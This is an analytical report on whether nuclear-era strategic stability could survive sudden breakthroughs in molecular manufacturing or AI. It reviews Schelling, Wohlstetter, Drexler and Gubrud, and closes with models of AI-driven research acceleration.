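# Whether a stable balance of power can survive a sudden breakthrough in military technology

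## What strategists mean by a stable balance of power

A balance of power is a distribution of military strength in which no state can expect to overpower its main rivals. In the best-known modern case, the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each came to hold enough nuclear weapons to ruin the other, and neither used them on the other. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, claimed in 1986 that such a balance could not survive the arrival of self-copying machines or advanced artificial intelligence, because even a very short lag behind a rival could then be fatal. Judging that claim requires knowing why a lag was not fatal before. The explanation rests on a few ideas that American strategists developed in the 1950s, when many of them thought the existing balance might fail.

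### Equal strength and the gain from moving first

Two states can be equally strong and still each have a reason to attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) illustrated this with two gunmen carrying revolvers in the Old West. They were balanced because either could kill the other, but whoever fired first had a good chance of surviving. Each therefore had a motive to fire early and knew that the other did too. If both were certain to live long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would have that motive. For Schelling, a nuclear balance is stable only when neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

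Stability can also exist where strength is very unequal. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe against attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have only a 10 per cent chance of surviving one, since about 200 aircraft would be left in either case. A rival with several thousand bombers cannot disarm a state with 200 safe ones by attacking first. A state with 2,000 exposed bombers would lose about nine-tenths of them if the enemy struck first, so in a crisis it has a strong reason to attack before the enemy does.

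The United States was in something like that position in the early 1950s. In 1953 it had 1,169 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union had 120, according to Michael Gerson's history of the idea in Colby and Gerson (2013), *Strategic Stability*. But in a war, the American bombers would have gathered at crowded overseas bases, many within Soviet reach. A team at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47 bombers that had moved there. By that calculation, a nearly tenfold lead in weapons gave the United States no security against a well-timed surprise attack.

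In his foreword to the same volume, Schelling derived the term "stability" from elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers after a disturbance and an unstable one quickly falls apart. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019) traces it to macroeconomics. In the physical sense, at least, stability depends on how a balance responds to a shock, so a balance can look calm for years without anyone learning whether it is stable.

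### Deterrence and the ability to strike second

Deterrence means dissuading a rival from attacking by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Nuclear deterrence works mostly through the threat of retaliation, since the defender cannot block the attack. In two American books of 1946, Bernard Brodie and William Borden disagreed about how far one could rely on this threat. According to Colby and Gerson, Brodie saw atomic bombs chiefly as a threat to cities and thought that no victory was worth having if retaliation followed. Borden expected the two sides' bombers to attack each other's bases, because an attacker who destroyed the enemy's power to retaliate could then attack its cities at leisure.

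Strategists came to use the term "counterforce" for Borden's kind of attack, which targets an opponent's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. The answer to it is a second-strike capability, meaning that enough forces would survive a surprise attack to inflict unacceptable damage in return. Brodie's reassurance holds only for a state that has this capability.

By the late 1950s many commentators assumed that any two nuclear powers had a stable balance more or less automatically. Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's study of the bomber bases, disputed this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959). He criticized the journalist Richard Rovere's remark that aggression would be madness even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere had assumed that the ten bombs would reach their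 targets. Wohlstetter supposed that the ten bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters that would fail only if they fell inside the bomb crater, and estimated the chance that one bomber would survive an attack at about one in a million.

Wohlstetter counted survival as only one of six hurdles for a retaliatory force. The force must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Because the chances multiply, a force with a four-in-five chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles would complete about a third of its missions. The enemy may also choose which hurdle to make harder. He concluded that deterrence in the 1960s was "neither assured nor impossible" and would depend on sustained effort.

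Wohlstetter's longer 1958 text of *The Delicate Balance of Terror* calls the balance precarious because thermonuclear weapons greatly favoured whoever struck first and because the technology was changing "with fantastic speed". Wohlstetter could point to the physicist Patrick Blackett, who wrote in 1956 that one could fairly safely disregard the possibility of a secret invention altering the whole military situation. A few pages later, Blackett doubted that a hydrogen bomb could fit on an intercontinental missile, when the fact that it could was still secret.

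Worry about breakthroughs is as old as the theory of stable deterrence. Some fears of the 1950s were exaggerated. The supposed bomber and missile "gaps" did not exist, and the United States ended the decade with the stronger nuclear force. Wohlstetter proposed continually adjusting bases, shelters and weapons, but he assumed there would be time to do so. His remedy works only if the threat grows no faster than the adjustments.

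### Why falling behind for some years was tolerable

By the 1960s, missiles in hardened underground silos and in submarines provided much of the answer to Wohlstetter. Such weapons changed what it meant to lag behind a rival. Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles, each in its own silo, and a rival fires two warheads at every silo. Each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. A missile survives only if both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so about 40 of the 1,000 missiles remain.

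If an attacker fires *k* warheads at each of *N* silos, and each warhead has a probability *p* of destroying its target, the expected number of surviving silos is *N*(1 − *p*)^*k*. In the table, the attacker still fires two warheads per silo, but its technology improves. The last column adds a second force of 100 missiles on submarines that the attacker cannot find.

| Kill chance per warhead | Silo missiles left | Total left, with 100 at sea |
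|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 350 |
| 80% | 40 | 140 |
| 90% | 10 | 110 |
| 95% | 2 or 3 | 102 or 103 |
| 99% | almost certainly none | 100 |

Whether 40 is enough to deter depends on how much damage the attacker would accept. In a similar illustration, Schelling supposed a requirement of 100, which the silos alone fail to meet at 80 per cent and the combined force meets in every row. If the rival pulls ahead over several years, and its warheads go from an 80 to a 90 per cent chance of a kill, the state that has fallen behind loses 30 of its expected survivors and still has 110. It can keep deterring without matching the rival's new warheads, as long as its own survivors stay above the required level. It can also restore the lost margin by digging deeper silos or sending more missiles to sea during the years of the rival's programme.

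Larger arsenals also helped keep the balance stable. Schelling assumed that each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying its target, and calculated how many an attacker must fire to leave the defender with fewer than 100 missiles. The attacker needs a little over 200 if the defender starts with 200, more than 800 if it starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800. A lead of two or three to one might be enough to disarm the other side when arsenals are small, but it might take ten to one when they are large. Schelling wrote that with large arsenals neither side need panic if it falls a little behind, and concluded that a high ceiling on missiles could be safer than a low one. But he thought the model much too simple to make a strong case for arms races.

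The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If the kills are independent, the number of surviving silo missiles will nearly always be between about 28 and 52. But a guidance error common to all the attacker's warheads could leave hundreds of missiles standing, and the loss of the defender's command links could leave 40 intact missiles with no order to fire. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) asked whether large numbers of hardened missiles would alone assure a stable deterrent. The last column depends entirely on the submarines staying hidden. Whether new technology could find them, or find mobile missiles on land, is a separate and disputed question.

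Improvements in weapons do not all affect stability in the same way. In the silo example, the attacker uses 2,000 warheads to destroy about 960 missiles. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses more than twice as many warheads as it destroys. If each carries three, it destroys about 2,880. *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (Chyba, 2020) uses this case to show that the effect of a technology depends on where a state puts it. Multiple warheads on missiles in vulnerable silos tempt an enemy to strike first. That temptation is much weaker when the warheads are on submarines the enemy cannot find, though they may still raise its fear of an overwhelming first strike.

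### Crises, arms races and two kinds of early attack

Instability can appear within minutes or over a decade. Crisis stability means that no rival would gain by striking first, even when tension is acute. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, described a situation without it in April 1958, when he protested against American flights over the Arctic with nuclear weapons aboard. He pointed out that meteors and electronic disturbances produced false images on Soviet radars too. If Soviet bombers took off on such warnings, as American ones did, he said, the two formations would sight each other over the ice and each would conclude that war had begun.

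Arms-race stability exists when no rival can gain by building up its weapons faster than the others. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been content for some years with a small long-range nuclear force, but early in 1962 he learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. According to *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013), fear for the survival of his forces seems to have helped persuade him both to send missiles to Cuba and to authorise a major build-up of long-range weapons.

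Acton regards the two kinds of instability as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for its weapons can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours or days, move them within months, or build more over several years. Its choice depends on how much time it believes it has. If a sudden breakthrough let a rival gain in months what used to take a decade, the state would face an arms-race problem with little more than the responses available in a crisis.

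Preemptive and preventive attacks differ in timing in the same way. A state attacks preemptively when it believes an enemy attack is imminent. President Eisenhower planned for this, telling his military chiefs that he intended to launch American bombers on the alert of an actual attack, because those left on the ground might never take off. A state attacks preventively when it expects its rival to be much stronger later, though no attack is in sight. American officials considered a preventive attack while the Soviet Union had few bombs, but NSC-68, the National Security Council's 1950 policy paper, rejected it as "generally unacceptable to Americans".

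Survivable forces greatly reduce the preemptive motive, since a state whose weapons will outlast an attack can wait to see whether the warning was false. They have less effect on the preventive motive, which they remove only while the state believes that its weapons will also survive whatever the rival builds next.

### A term without an agreed definition

Strategists have never settled what "strategic stability" means. In 1955 a panel led by MIT president James Killian told Eisenhower to expect a time when each superpower could destroy the other regardless of who struck first. The panel called this a period of "instability" and urged the government to put it off as long as possible, but later strategists treated the same condition as the model of stability. According to PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), Washington and Moscow first agreed on a use of the term in a joint statement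 of June 1990, near the end of the Cold War.

Strategists now use "strategic stability" to mean anything from the absence of incentives to use or build up nuclear weapons, to the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers, to general international harmony. Acton reports that many Chinese writers consider balance and symmetry part of the concept, and so doubt that it applies to a relationship as unequal as China's with the United States. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) require that deterrence work in both directions and that no rival have a rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use.

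Some critics object to the idea itself. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, notes that the United States pursued stability and nuclear coercion at the same time, and that Schelling recommended both. Even Wohlstetter came to reject the concept. In 1988 he and Stephen Prowse complained that it attributed war to a mistaken fear of attack, when states have many other motives. Acton replies that nobody claimed otherwise. In his view, politics brings states to the edge of war, and the question about weapons is whether fear of the other side moving first then leads them to fight. That seems right, but it limits the concept, since war can still break out when a balance is stable in this sense.

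This report uses Chyba's definition of strategic stability, which combines crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability requires that states see no gain in deliberately using nuclear weapons first, because devastating retaliation would follow, and that the situation can withstand false alarms and failures of command. Arms-race stability requires incentives to avoid cycles of action and reaction that could end in deployments favouring a first strike. Chyba's definition concerns nuclear use, but non-nuclear weapons that could disarm a nuclear power also affect stability. Beliefs about these weapons matter too, because a new weapon that works badly can still upset the balance if a rival thinks it works.

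## Drexler's and Gubrud's arguments that the balance would fail

Wohlstetter's remedy for a fragile balance was to keep adjusting bases, shelters and weapons as the threat changed. Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that replicating machines or advanced AI would leave no time for such adjustments. He gave the balance of power only a short paragraph, in a chapter that reviews possible policies and finds most of them inadequate, including voluntary restraint, a worldwide ban, conquest and an all-out unilateral effort. His reasons are spread across that chapter and the one before it. Eleven years later Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, put rough numbers on Drexler's argument and changed it in important ways.

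### Why a lag of one day might matter

Drexler's book centres on the assembler, a proposed molecular device that would build things atom by atom, including copies of itself. Nobody has built one, and researchers dispute whether anyone could. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with Drexler (2015), he aimed in the book to estimate the boundary between what seems likely to be possible and what does not. The book's speeds and quantities therefore describe what the technology might eventually achieve. The first working devices, which a rival would face first, could fall far short of that.

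Replication is one reason to expect an abrupt change. A tank factory produces tanks at a fairly steady rate, and a state that wants them faster must spend years building more factories. Assemblers could make more assemblers, so a state with a handful might soon have an enormous number and could then use them all to make weapons.

The state might also have its weapon designs ready. Drexler used the term "design-ahead" for designing something before the tools to build it exist. He hoped the leading power would use this head start to prepare safeguards, but he doubted it would be enough. He argued that a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system that could stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. He therefore expected a dangerous period in which attackers had the new tools and defenders could not yet counter them.

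AI could shorten the design work. Drexler imagined automated engineering systems working a million times faster than human engineers. At that rate, a one-day lead would equal about 2,700 years of human design work. Building and testing would still take time, though assemblers might speed up both. A state could also have its AI systems design better ones, and its lead might then widen without further help from its scientists.

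Drexler argued that the coming breakthroughs would be "too abrupt and destabilizing for the old balance to continue". In the past, he wrote, a country could lag several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, but with swift replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

However much the leader gains in a day, a lag is fatal only if those gains can defeat the forces that the other side has kept safe. A thousandfold rise in factory output does not by itself locate a submarine, and Drexler does not explain in his paragraph on the balance of power how the leader would do so. Elsewhere in the chapter, he observed that nuclear weapons can smash armies and spread terror but cannot directly occupy territory or rule people, whereas an aggressive state could use the new technologies to seize and rule even a nation of determined resisters. This explains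 why victory would be worth more, but not how the victor would escape retaliation.

Drexler returned to the subject in a 1991 book with two co-authors. In one of its scenarios, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, strategists play war games involving nanotechnology and are shaken by the results. They keep finding ways for a technologically superior power to make a safe preemptive move, and they doubt that defences would arrive in time. The war games are invented, so they illustrate the fear but don't add evidence for it.

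### Four premises and two conclusions

Drexler did not set his argument out in steps. It seems to need four premises:

1. The new capability would arrive and grow faster than rivals could respond (the suddenness premise).
2. Even a short lead would let the leader disarm or dominate its rivals, nuclear weapons included (the decisiveness premise).
3. States could not reliably tell how close a rival was to the breakthrough (the concealment premise).
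4. Under these conditions a fearful state would gain by attacking early (the first-strike premise).

Drexler held that the democracies could probably not achieve a major strategic breakthrough in perfect secrecy, because too many people would be working on it for too many years and the Soviet leadership would find out. But he thought that inspectors could not establish how far the work had got. Inspection can limit the size of a secret nuclear force because the weapons require certain isotopes of rare metals, and reactors and weapons systems are fairly large. Dangerous replicators, by contrast, would be microscopic, and AI software has no physical bulk. Both technologies also grow out of ordinary biochemistry and computing in small steps, with no natural point at which a treaty could halt work. A rival would probably know that a programme existed, but not whether it was ten years or ten days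 from success.

This leads to two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The first is that a balance could not be maintained. If the breakthrough is sudden and decisive, and rivals reach it even days apart, whoever gets there first can overpower the rest before they catch up. This holds even if nobody is frightened or deceived.

The other argument is that a balance would be unstable even if states managed to maintain it. Drexler considered joint development, in which the democracies and the Soviet bloc would share their tools and information. This would remove the lag, but he argued that balance does not ensure stability. Like Schelling, he used the example of two evenly matched gunmen who each gain by shooting first. Unless the partners planned and controlled joint development carefully, it would arm both sides without protecting either.

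This second conclusion does not depend on the breakthrough being sudden, and it does not quite follow from the premise that a lead would be decisive. That premise is about what a state can do with better weapons than its rival, while the gunmen have the same weapons and differ only in who fires first. Suppose each side's defences reliably stop this month's weapons but would fail against next month's. A month's lead would be decisive, yet neither side would gain by shooting first today. A critic might therefore reject either conclusion and still have to answer the other.

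Drexler supports the gunmen's predicament mostly by asking, rhetorically, whether anyone could rule out that one side would discover how to disarm the other without suffering for it. This doesn't show that such a strike would be possible. Doubt alone may be enough to unsettle a balance, since states act on what they believe about weapons. But Drexler also gave reasons to think defence could win in the end. Defenders fight on home ground, with prepared positions, local knowledge and stockpiles, and living cells still defend themselves against viruses after a billion years of competition. He saw no reason why assemblers should permanently favour attack. By his own account, the gunmen's predicament might therefore last only until somebody built adequate defences.

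### Drexler's two predictions about a threatened rival

Drexler is least consistent about the first-strike premise. In discussing an all-out unilateral effort, he warned that if the democracies developed nanotechnology in a secret military programme, Soviet analysts would fear a subtle but decisive weapon, perhaps based on programmable "germs". Depending on the circumstances, he wrote, the opponents might choose to attack "while they still could". This attack would be preventive, whereas the gunmen's motive is preemptive.

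A few pages later, Drexler was much more hopeful. He argued that if the democracies are strong when the breakthroughs approach, and avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory, their opponents "will presumably see no advantage in attacking". He concluded that the democracies could probably do without Soviet cooperation if necessary.

The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, because the warning concerns a secret military programme and the reassurance concerns an open effort by a power that has made itself as unthreatening as it can. But in the previous chapter, Drexler had expected that power, his "leading force", to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage. He thought that if the outcome of an arms race was in doubt, it would likely use its strength to stop any opponent from catching up.

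It is hard to see how a government could do that without threatening its opponents' control over their territory. By his own account, even checking that a rival was not developing these technologies would require constant, intimate inspection of its laboratories. Perhaps he meant that the leader would put up a defensive system that made its rivals' weapons useless and otherwise leave them alone, but a government that relies on those weapons for its independence might still feel threatened.

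Timing makes this worse, because the rival has to decide before the breakthrough, when it can judge the leader only by its present conduct and promises. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem, because a rising state cannot bind itself in advance not to exploit its future power. Drexler saw the difficulty and proposed open institutions whose aims would have so much "built-in inertia" that even opponents might have some confidence in them. His optimistic prediction depends almost entirely on whether anyone could build such institutions and whether a frightened rival would trust them.

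### Gubrud's arms race between equals

Gubrud wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) when the United States had no serious military rival and Pentagon planners were beginning to write about future "peer competitors". He thought people who imagine future weapons commonly assume only their own side will have them. In his view, the American victory over Iraq in 1991 was no guide, because Iraq was outnumbered, had no allies and used technology a generation old. He wanted to know what would happen if two roughly equal powers both had assemblers.

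Gubrud applied the Cold War tests of arms-race stability and crisis stability. He argued that replicating machines would fail the first test badly, because even a small head start in building could bring a large advantage.

Gubrud described production in stages. Primary machines would copy themselves, perhaps in as little as fifteen minutes, until they ran short of material or energy. They would then build secondary production systems that would make the weapons or assemble themselves into weapons. Each stage might take minutes to hours, and the whole build-up as little as a day. He expected early machines to be slower and to need special feedstocks and controlled environments such as vats of fluid.

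While the machines are still multiplying, a state falls behind by roughly another factor of two for each generation it misses. If a generation takes fifteen minutes, a state that starts an hour late misses four generations and is behind by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1. If the machines double in number every *T* minutes and one state starts *d* minutes late, the leader's advantage is 2^(*d*/*T*). The fifteen-minute figure is a guess about mature technology, and the size of the advantage depends on it.

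| Doubling time | One hour late | One day late | Thirty days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | leader reaches resource limits first | leader reaches resource limits first |
| 1 day | 1.03 to 1 | 2 to 1 | a billion to 1, if resources last |
| 30 days | about even | 1.02 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 year | about even | about even | 1.06 to 1 |

Drexler's one-day lag is potentially fatal in the top row. If the machines take a day to double, it puts the lagging side behind by a factor of two, which is serious but may be survivable. If they take a month, it hardly matters. A day's lag could therefore be fatal only if the machines replicate within hours or if the speed comes from another source, such as the AI engineers that Drexler imagined.

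Gubrud thought that a large imbalance in deployed hardware might let one side strike with impunity, and that even a few-to-one advantage might assure success. Schelling had found large arsenals reassuring because an attacker might need a ten-to-one lead to disarm them. If forces double every fifteen minutes, a state gains a tenfold lead by starting about fifty minutes before its rival. Nobody knows the equivalent ratio for weapons that do not exist, but large numbers would protect a defender much less than they did with missiles.

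Resource limits make an early attack more tempting. Suppose two states have equal resources, each starts with one machine, and each runs out of material after forty doublings. If the machines double every fifteen minutes, the leader reaches its limit after ten hours. A rival that began an hour late then has one-sixteenth as many machines. Half an hour later it has a quarter as many, and after another half hour it has the same number. The longer the delay, the larger the lead and the longer it lasts. A leader that wants to use its advantage must do so almost at once, before the rival catches up.

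As Gubrud said, it is also unrealistic to assume that both sides have equal resources and equal machines. One side's replicators would copy faster, its computers would be more capable, or it would control more territory. Small differences would matter a great deal. If two states start with the same number of machines, and one state's double every fourteen minutes while the other's double every fifteen, the faster state will have about seven times as many after ten hours, provided neither has hit its limit.

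He expected such differences to tempt both sides. A state that knew its resources were inferior might start building secretly and early. Once its enemies noticed, it might feel it had to use its advantage before losing it. An established power that saw a newcomer building up fast might feel compelled to attack while it was still ahead.

It is less clear who would start the arms race. Gubrud thought that states would probably begin cautiously, each responding to what it saw the others do. But the weapons would cost so little that any state with the technology that did not arm on a huge scale would be holding back by choice, and he doubted that a very large gap between what states could cheaply build and what they had built would last long. His evidence was the nuclear arms race, which went ahead even though people had foreseen the danger. That is a reasonable warning, but a single case cannot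 tell us much about how long restraint would last when both sides know that a race might be over in a day.

### Why mixed forces would reward the first to strike

If both sides in the race reached their limits with similar forces, they might deter each other from going to war. Gubrud argued that they would still face crisis instability, especially in places that nobody owns, such as the oceans and space.

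Gubrud expected that once the build-up was well advanced, swarms of tiny sensors would make it impossible to hide anything as large as a missile submarine in open water. The 100 missiles at sea that survived in every row of the silo example would no longer be safe. He also expected small fighting machines from both sides to fill the same water, each within close reach of an enemy.

A state could then order all its machines to fire at the same instant. The victim's machines might have standing orders to fight back automatically, but those not yet under attack would need a warning from the others. Even at the speed of light, a warning would take about 20 milliseconds to cross 6,000 kilometres of ocean. If each attacker can destroy its nearest target in less time than that, much of the defending force would be destroyed before the warning reached it.

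The advantage of striking first grows as both forces grow. In a fixed volume of sea, having eight times as many machines halves the average distance between neighbours, and the time needed to strike falls with it. Gubrud thought the argument was even stronger in low Earth orbit, where some weapons might strike at or near the speed of light. Along land borders the time could not shrink towards zero, because missiles would still have to reach targets deep inside a country, but very fast missiles stationed at the border might leave only minutes. He allowed that settlements far out in space would eventually be beyond the reach of any plausible first strike, which would make one less tempting.

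This argument is more precise than Drexler's gunmen, since it gives a mechanism and some idea of where the mechanism would apply. But as Gubrud noticed, a surprise attack of this kind destroys the forces that are mixed together, not those deep inside the victim's territory. A commander might reason that fighting could stay in the contested zones while each side's remaining weapons protected its homeland. Gubrud answered that in so massive and tense a confrontation "a war would find a way to start itself". He may be right, but he did not derive this expectation from the mechanism, which supports only the conclusion that there would be a strong incentive to strike first at sea and in orbit.

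### Why Gubrud doubted that one state would get far ahead

Gubrud thought that a state with a large enough lead could defeat a nuclear power. Its machines might dig deep shelters for its whole population within days and produce interceptors in almost any number. It might also send devices the size of small insects into the rival's bases, to disable the weapons quietly or swarm over them at a chosen moment. He judged that an advanced state could probably become able to disarm even the United States of 1997 with impunity. A backward nuclear power that discovered such devices would have to decide very quickly whether they were there to spy, which states usually tolerate, or to attack, because it might get no further warning.

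He pointed out that all of these scenarios assume the other side does not respond. A worried nuclear power could hide its weapons better, or design new ones to get past the defences. He estimated that any of the larger nuclear states could build tens of thousands of warheads within a decade using conventional technology, and that assemblers could raise the number to millions. Radiation would probably damage nanomachines easily, so states might add weapons meant to contaminate whole regions. He thought the result would be a new balance of terror, far more terrifying than the old one and perhaps still unstable.

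He also doubted that any state would get far enough ahead to try. The earlier a country wanted assemblers, the more steeply the cost would rise, so even the United States would have to pay a great deal for a lead of a few years. The technology was likely to grow out of an industry spread over several countries, and states that could not afford a crash programme might not be far behind. He expected several powers to develop assemblers at about the same time. A country that did gain a decisive lead would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose a world order on the others.

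Gubrud's own arithmetic makes arrival at "more or less the same time" a demanding condition. If mature machines can exhaust a country's resources in hours, a one-month lead is overwhelming, and a lead of a few years is far more than any state would need. Even near-simultaneous arrival could therefore leave one state with a decisive lead, unless something protects the laggards in the meantime. Gubrud seems to rely on several protections. Early machines would be slow. Nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very refined, and even then politicians might not dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal. He also thought that democratic leaders would recoil from an unprovoked war, even against a rival whose nuclear weapons they could neutralise. If these assumptions held, the suddenness premise would be true only of the technology's later stages, not the early ones,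 when a lead would matter most.

Gubrud argued that the balance could fail even if no state could obtain a decisive lead, because rivals would still fear one. He called their wish to prevent such a lead the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. Drexler saw the danger in a leader that could overpower everyone else, whereas Gubrud thought roughly equal states could start the same race by misjudging their rivals' prospects. The race would then create the mixed and vulnerable forces that reward a first strike. Gubrud's argument therefore depends much less on the premise that a lead would be decisive.

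### Automated industry without assemblers

Gubrud held that advanced AI could lead to much the same dilemmas without assemblers, which may prove impossible. He argued that people set the limits on military production. They tire, make mistakes, resist being sent to senseless wars, and take about twenty years each to educate. An AI system able to do their work could be copied as fast as industry could make the computers to run it. Once such systems ran the mines and factories as well as the weapons, the whole war machine could go into action without delay or resistance.

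A fully automated industry is a kind of replicator, because it can build the parts for another one. Gubrud conceded that it would probably copy itself much more slowly than molecular machines would. AI alone might move the world to the lower rows of the table above, where a day's delay makes almost no difference to the quantity of weapons and a year's delay may halve it. In terms of numbers, that is a much weaker threat than Gubrud's fifteen-minute replicators. For a short lead in AI to be decisive, it would have to bring better designs, better plans or some new way of finding and disabling the enemy's forces.

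Gubrud thought the worst case was for assemblers to arrive at the same time as advanced AI, or after it. AI systems doing the engineering could then move from the first working assembler to full deployment too quickly for anyone to control. If assemblers came first, governments might have time to absorb the implications of self-copying factories before AI could design for them. On this view, the order of the inventions matters as well as the speed of each. Drexler leaves out that order when he writes of a single lag.

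### Weapons that a state has not yet built

Gubrud thought the danger lay in huge quantities of weapons, so he was less pessimistic than Drexler about inspection. He thought states could verify each other's promises not to build such masses of arms, or prepare the facilities for them, if they opened their territory to monitoring. He wanted such rules and a ban on weapons in orbit in place before any confrontation began, because he expected a weak agreement to collapse in the first serious crisis. In the long run he saw no safe alternative to an integrated international security system.

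If a state can build a stockpile of weapons in a day, inspectors who find none today learn little about next week. Treder (2005), a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, made this point central to his warning in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*. He argued that nuclear weapons require large research and industrial efforts, which other states can track fairly easily. With molecular manufacturing, a state could test designs quickly and cheaply and then produce vast numbers of weapons overnight. Its neighbours would have to estimate what it might make in the near future, which he thought would be nearly impossible.

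Treder acknowledged that this uncertainty might make states more cautious, but he thought it might also tempt them to strike early to keep the technology from spreading. He called such attacks preemptive, though the usual term is preventive. He did not explain how to tell which effect would be stronger.

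## How suddenly a breakthrough could come and how long a lead would last

Drexler's claim that a lag of one day could be fatal combines three events that could happen at very different speeds: scientists discover how to build the new technology, the technology multiplies or improves, and a government turns it into weapons its forces can use. If the discovery takes years of visible work, or the weapons take years to build, rivals have time for the adjustments Wohlstetter recommended.

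### Whether anyone could build an assembler

Drexler's best-known critic, the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley, argued that a machine placing atoms one by one would need several manipulators around each atom, that these would be too bulky to fit, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had not proposed such manipulators, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) already assemble molecules precisely. Open Philanthropy interviewed five specialists, including Drexler, and none suggested that the two men's exchange in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* had settled the matter.

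The US National Academy of Sciences reported no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but said nobody could yet predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such machines. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that they were possible. Open Philanthropy thought this criticism might apply only to the assemblers described in Drexler's 1986 book. Drexler later proposed something more like a desktop factory, and he considers his analysis of the early assemblers less certain than his analysis of the factory.

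The premise that a breakthrough could be sudden depends most on how fast production could grow. In his later book *Nanosystems*, Drexler proposed production systems that could double their own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). At that rate, capital would double between eight and nine times a day, so a rival one day behind would have about 1/400 as much. If the Academy was right, though, nobody can yet know whether production could grow that fast.

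The dispute seems to have faded without being settled. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, report that the field has played down Drexler's idea in favour of more modest goals. They still think the idea may be feasible, since ribosomes already assemble molecules, scanning tunnelling microscopes can move single atoms, and three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize for work on controllable molecules. These examples are some evidence that precise assembly is possible, but much weaker evidence that a factory could copy itself in three hours.

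A sudden discovery looks unlikely here. Open Philanthropy's interviewees thought a jump in dangerous capability was extremely unlikely to surprise someone watching the field closely, unless a government ran a secret Manhattan Project, and they disagreed about how plausible such a project was. Even the most optimistic of them, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, thought development might take up to a decade with heavy investment and agreement on a route. But slow development can still end in rapid growth, and Open Philanthropy did not settle how much time would pass between the first signs that the technology works and its deployment.

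### How AI could speed up its own improvement

AI systems already help to build their successors. Many leading researchers expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technological revolution did. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) traces this expectation to the idea that AI will automate AI research.

The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems take over more of the research and their developer runs many copies at once. The copies find better algorithms, training methods and data, which make the next systems more capable or cheaper to run. The developer then puts those systems to work, and the effective workforce grows again. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's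 running costs, one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

AI researchers can use better software almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* therefore concentrates on improvements that run on existing hardware. If these are enough to sustain a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, the time needed to build factories doesn't limit the loop's speed.

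But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the existence of a feedback loop does not establish how fast anything will grow. Computer chips, for example, have long helped engineers design better chips without causing runaway growth. Runaway growth depends on each round of improvement taking less time than the last.

If AI capability doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, the second doubling takes 3.2 months and the third about 2.6. The fourteenth, about nineteen months in, takes less than a week. If each doubling instead takes 20 per cent more time than the last, the fourteenth takes over three and a half years.

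Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition for progress to accelerate by itself. It depends on how much faster new improvements arrive when existing algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. If improvements arrive more than 1 per cent faster, the percentage growth rate rises. If they arrive less than 1 per cent faster, growth continues but gradually fades.

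Better algorithms affect the pace of discovery in two ways. They change how hard it is to find further improvements, and they make AI systems better researchers. Progress accelerates without outside help if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1,

where *a* is the direct effect of a 1 per cent gain in efficiency on the rate of discovery, *c* is its effect on AI capability, and *b* is the effect of a 1 per cent gain in capability on the rate of discovery, all in per cent. With illustrative values of 0.4 for *a*, 0.4 for *b* and 2 for *c*, the sum is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If research then starts to wait for something that AI cannot supply, and *b* falls to 0.2, the sum drops to 0.8 and the acceleration ends.

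### What could slow the loop

The supply of computing power for experiments might cause such a fall. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data available would rule out an explosion driven by software alone if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether it does. Small experiments need little computing power, but their results may not hold for large models.

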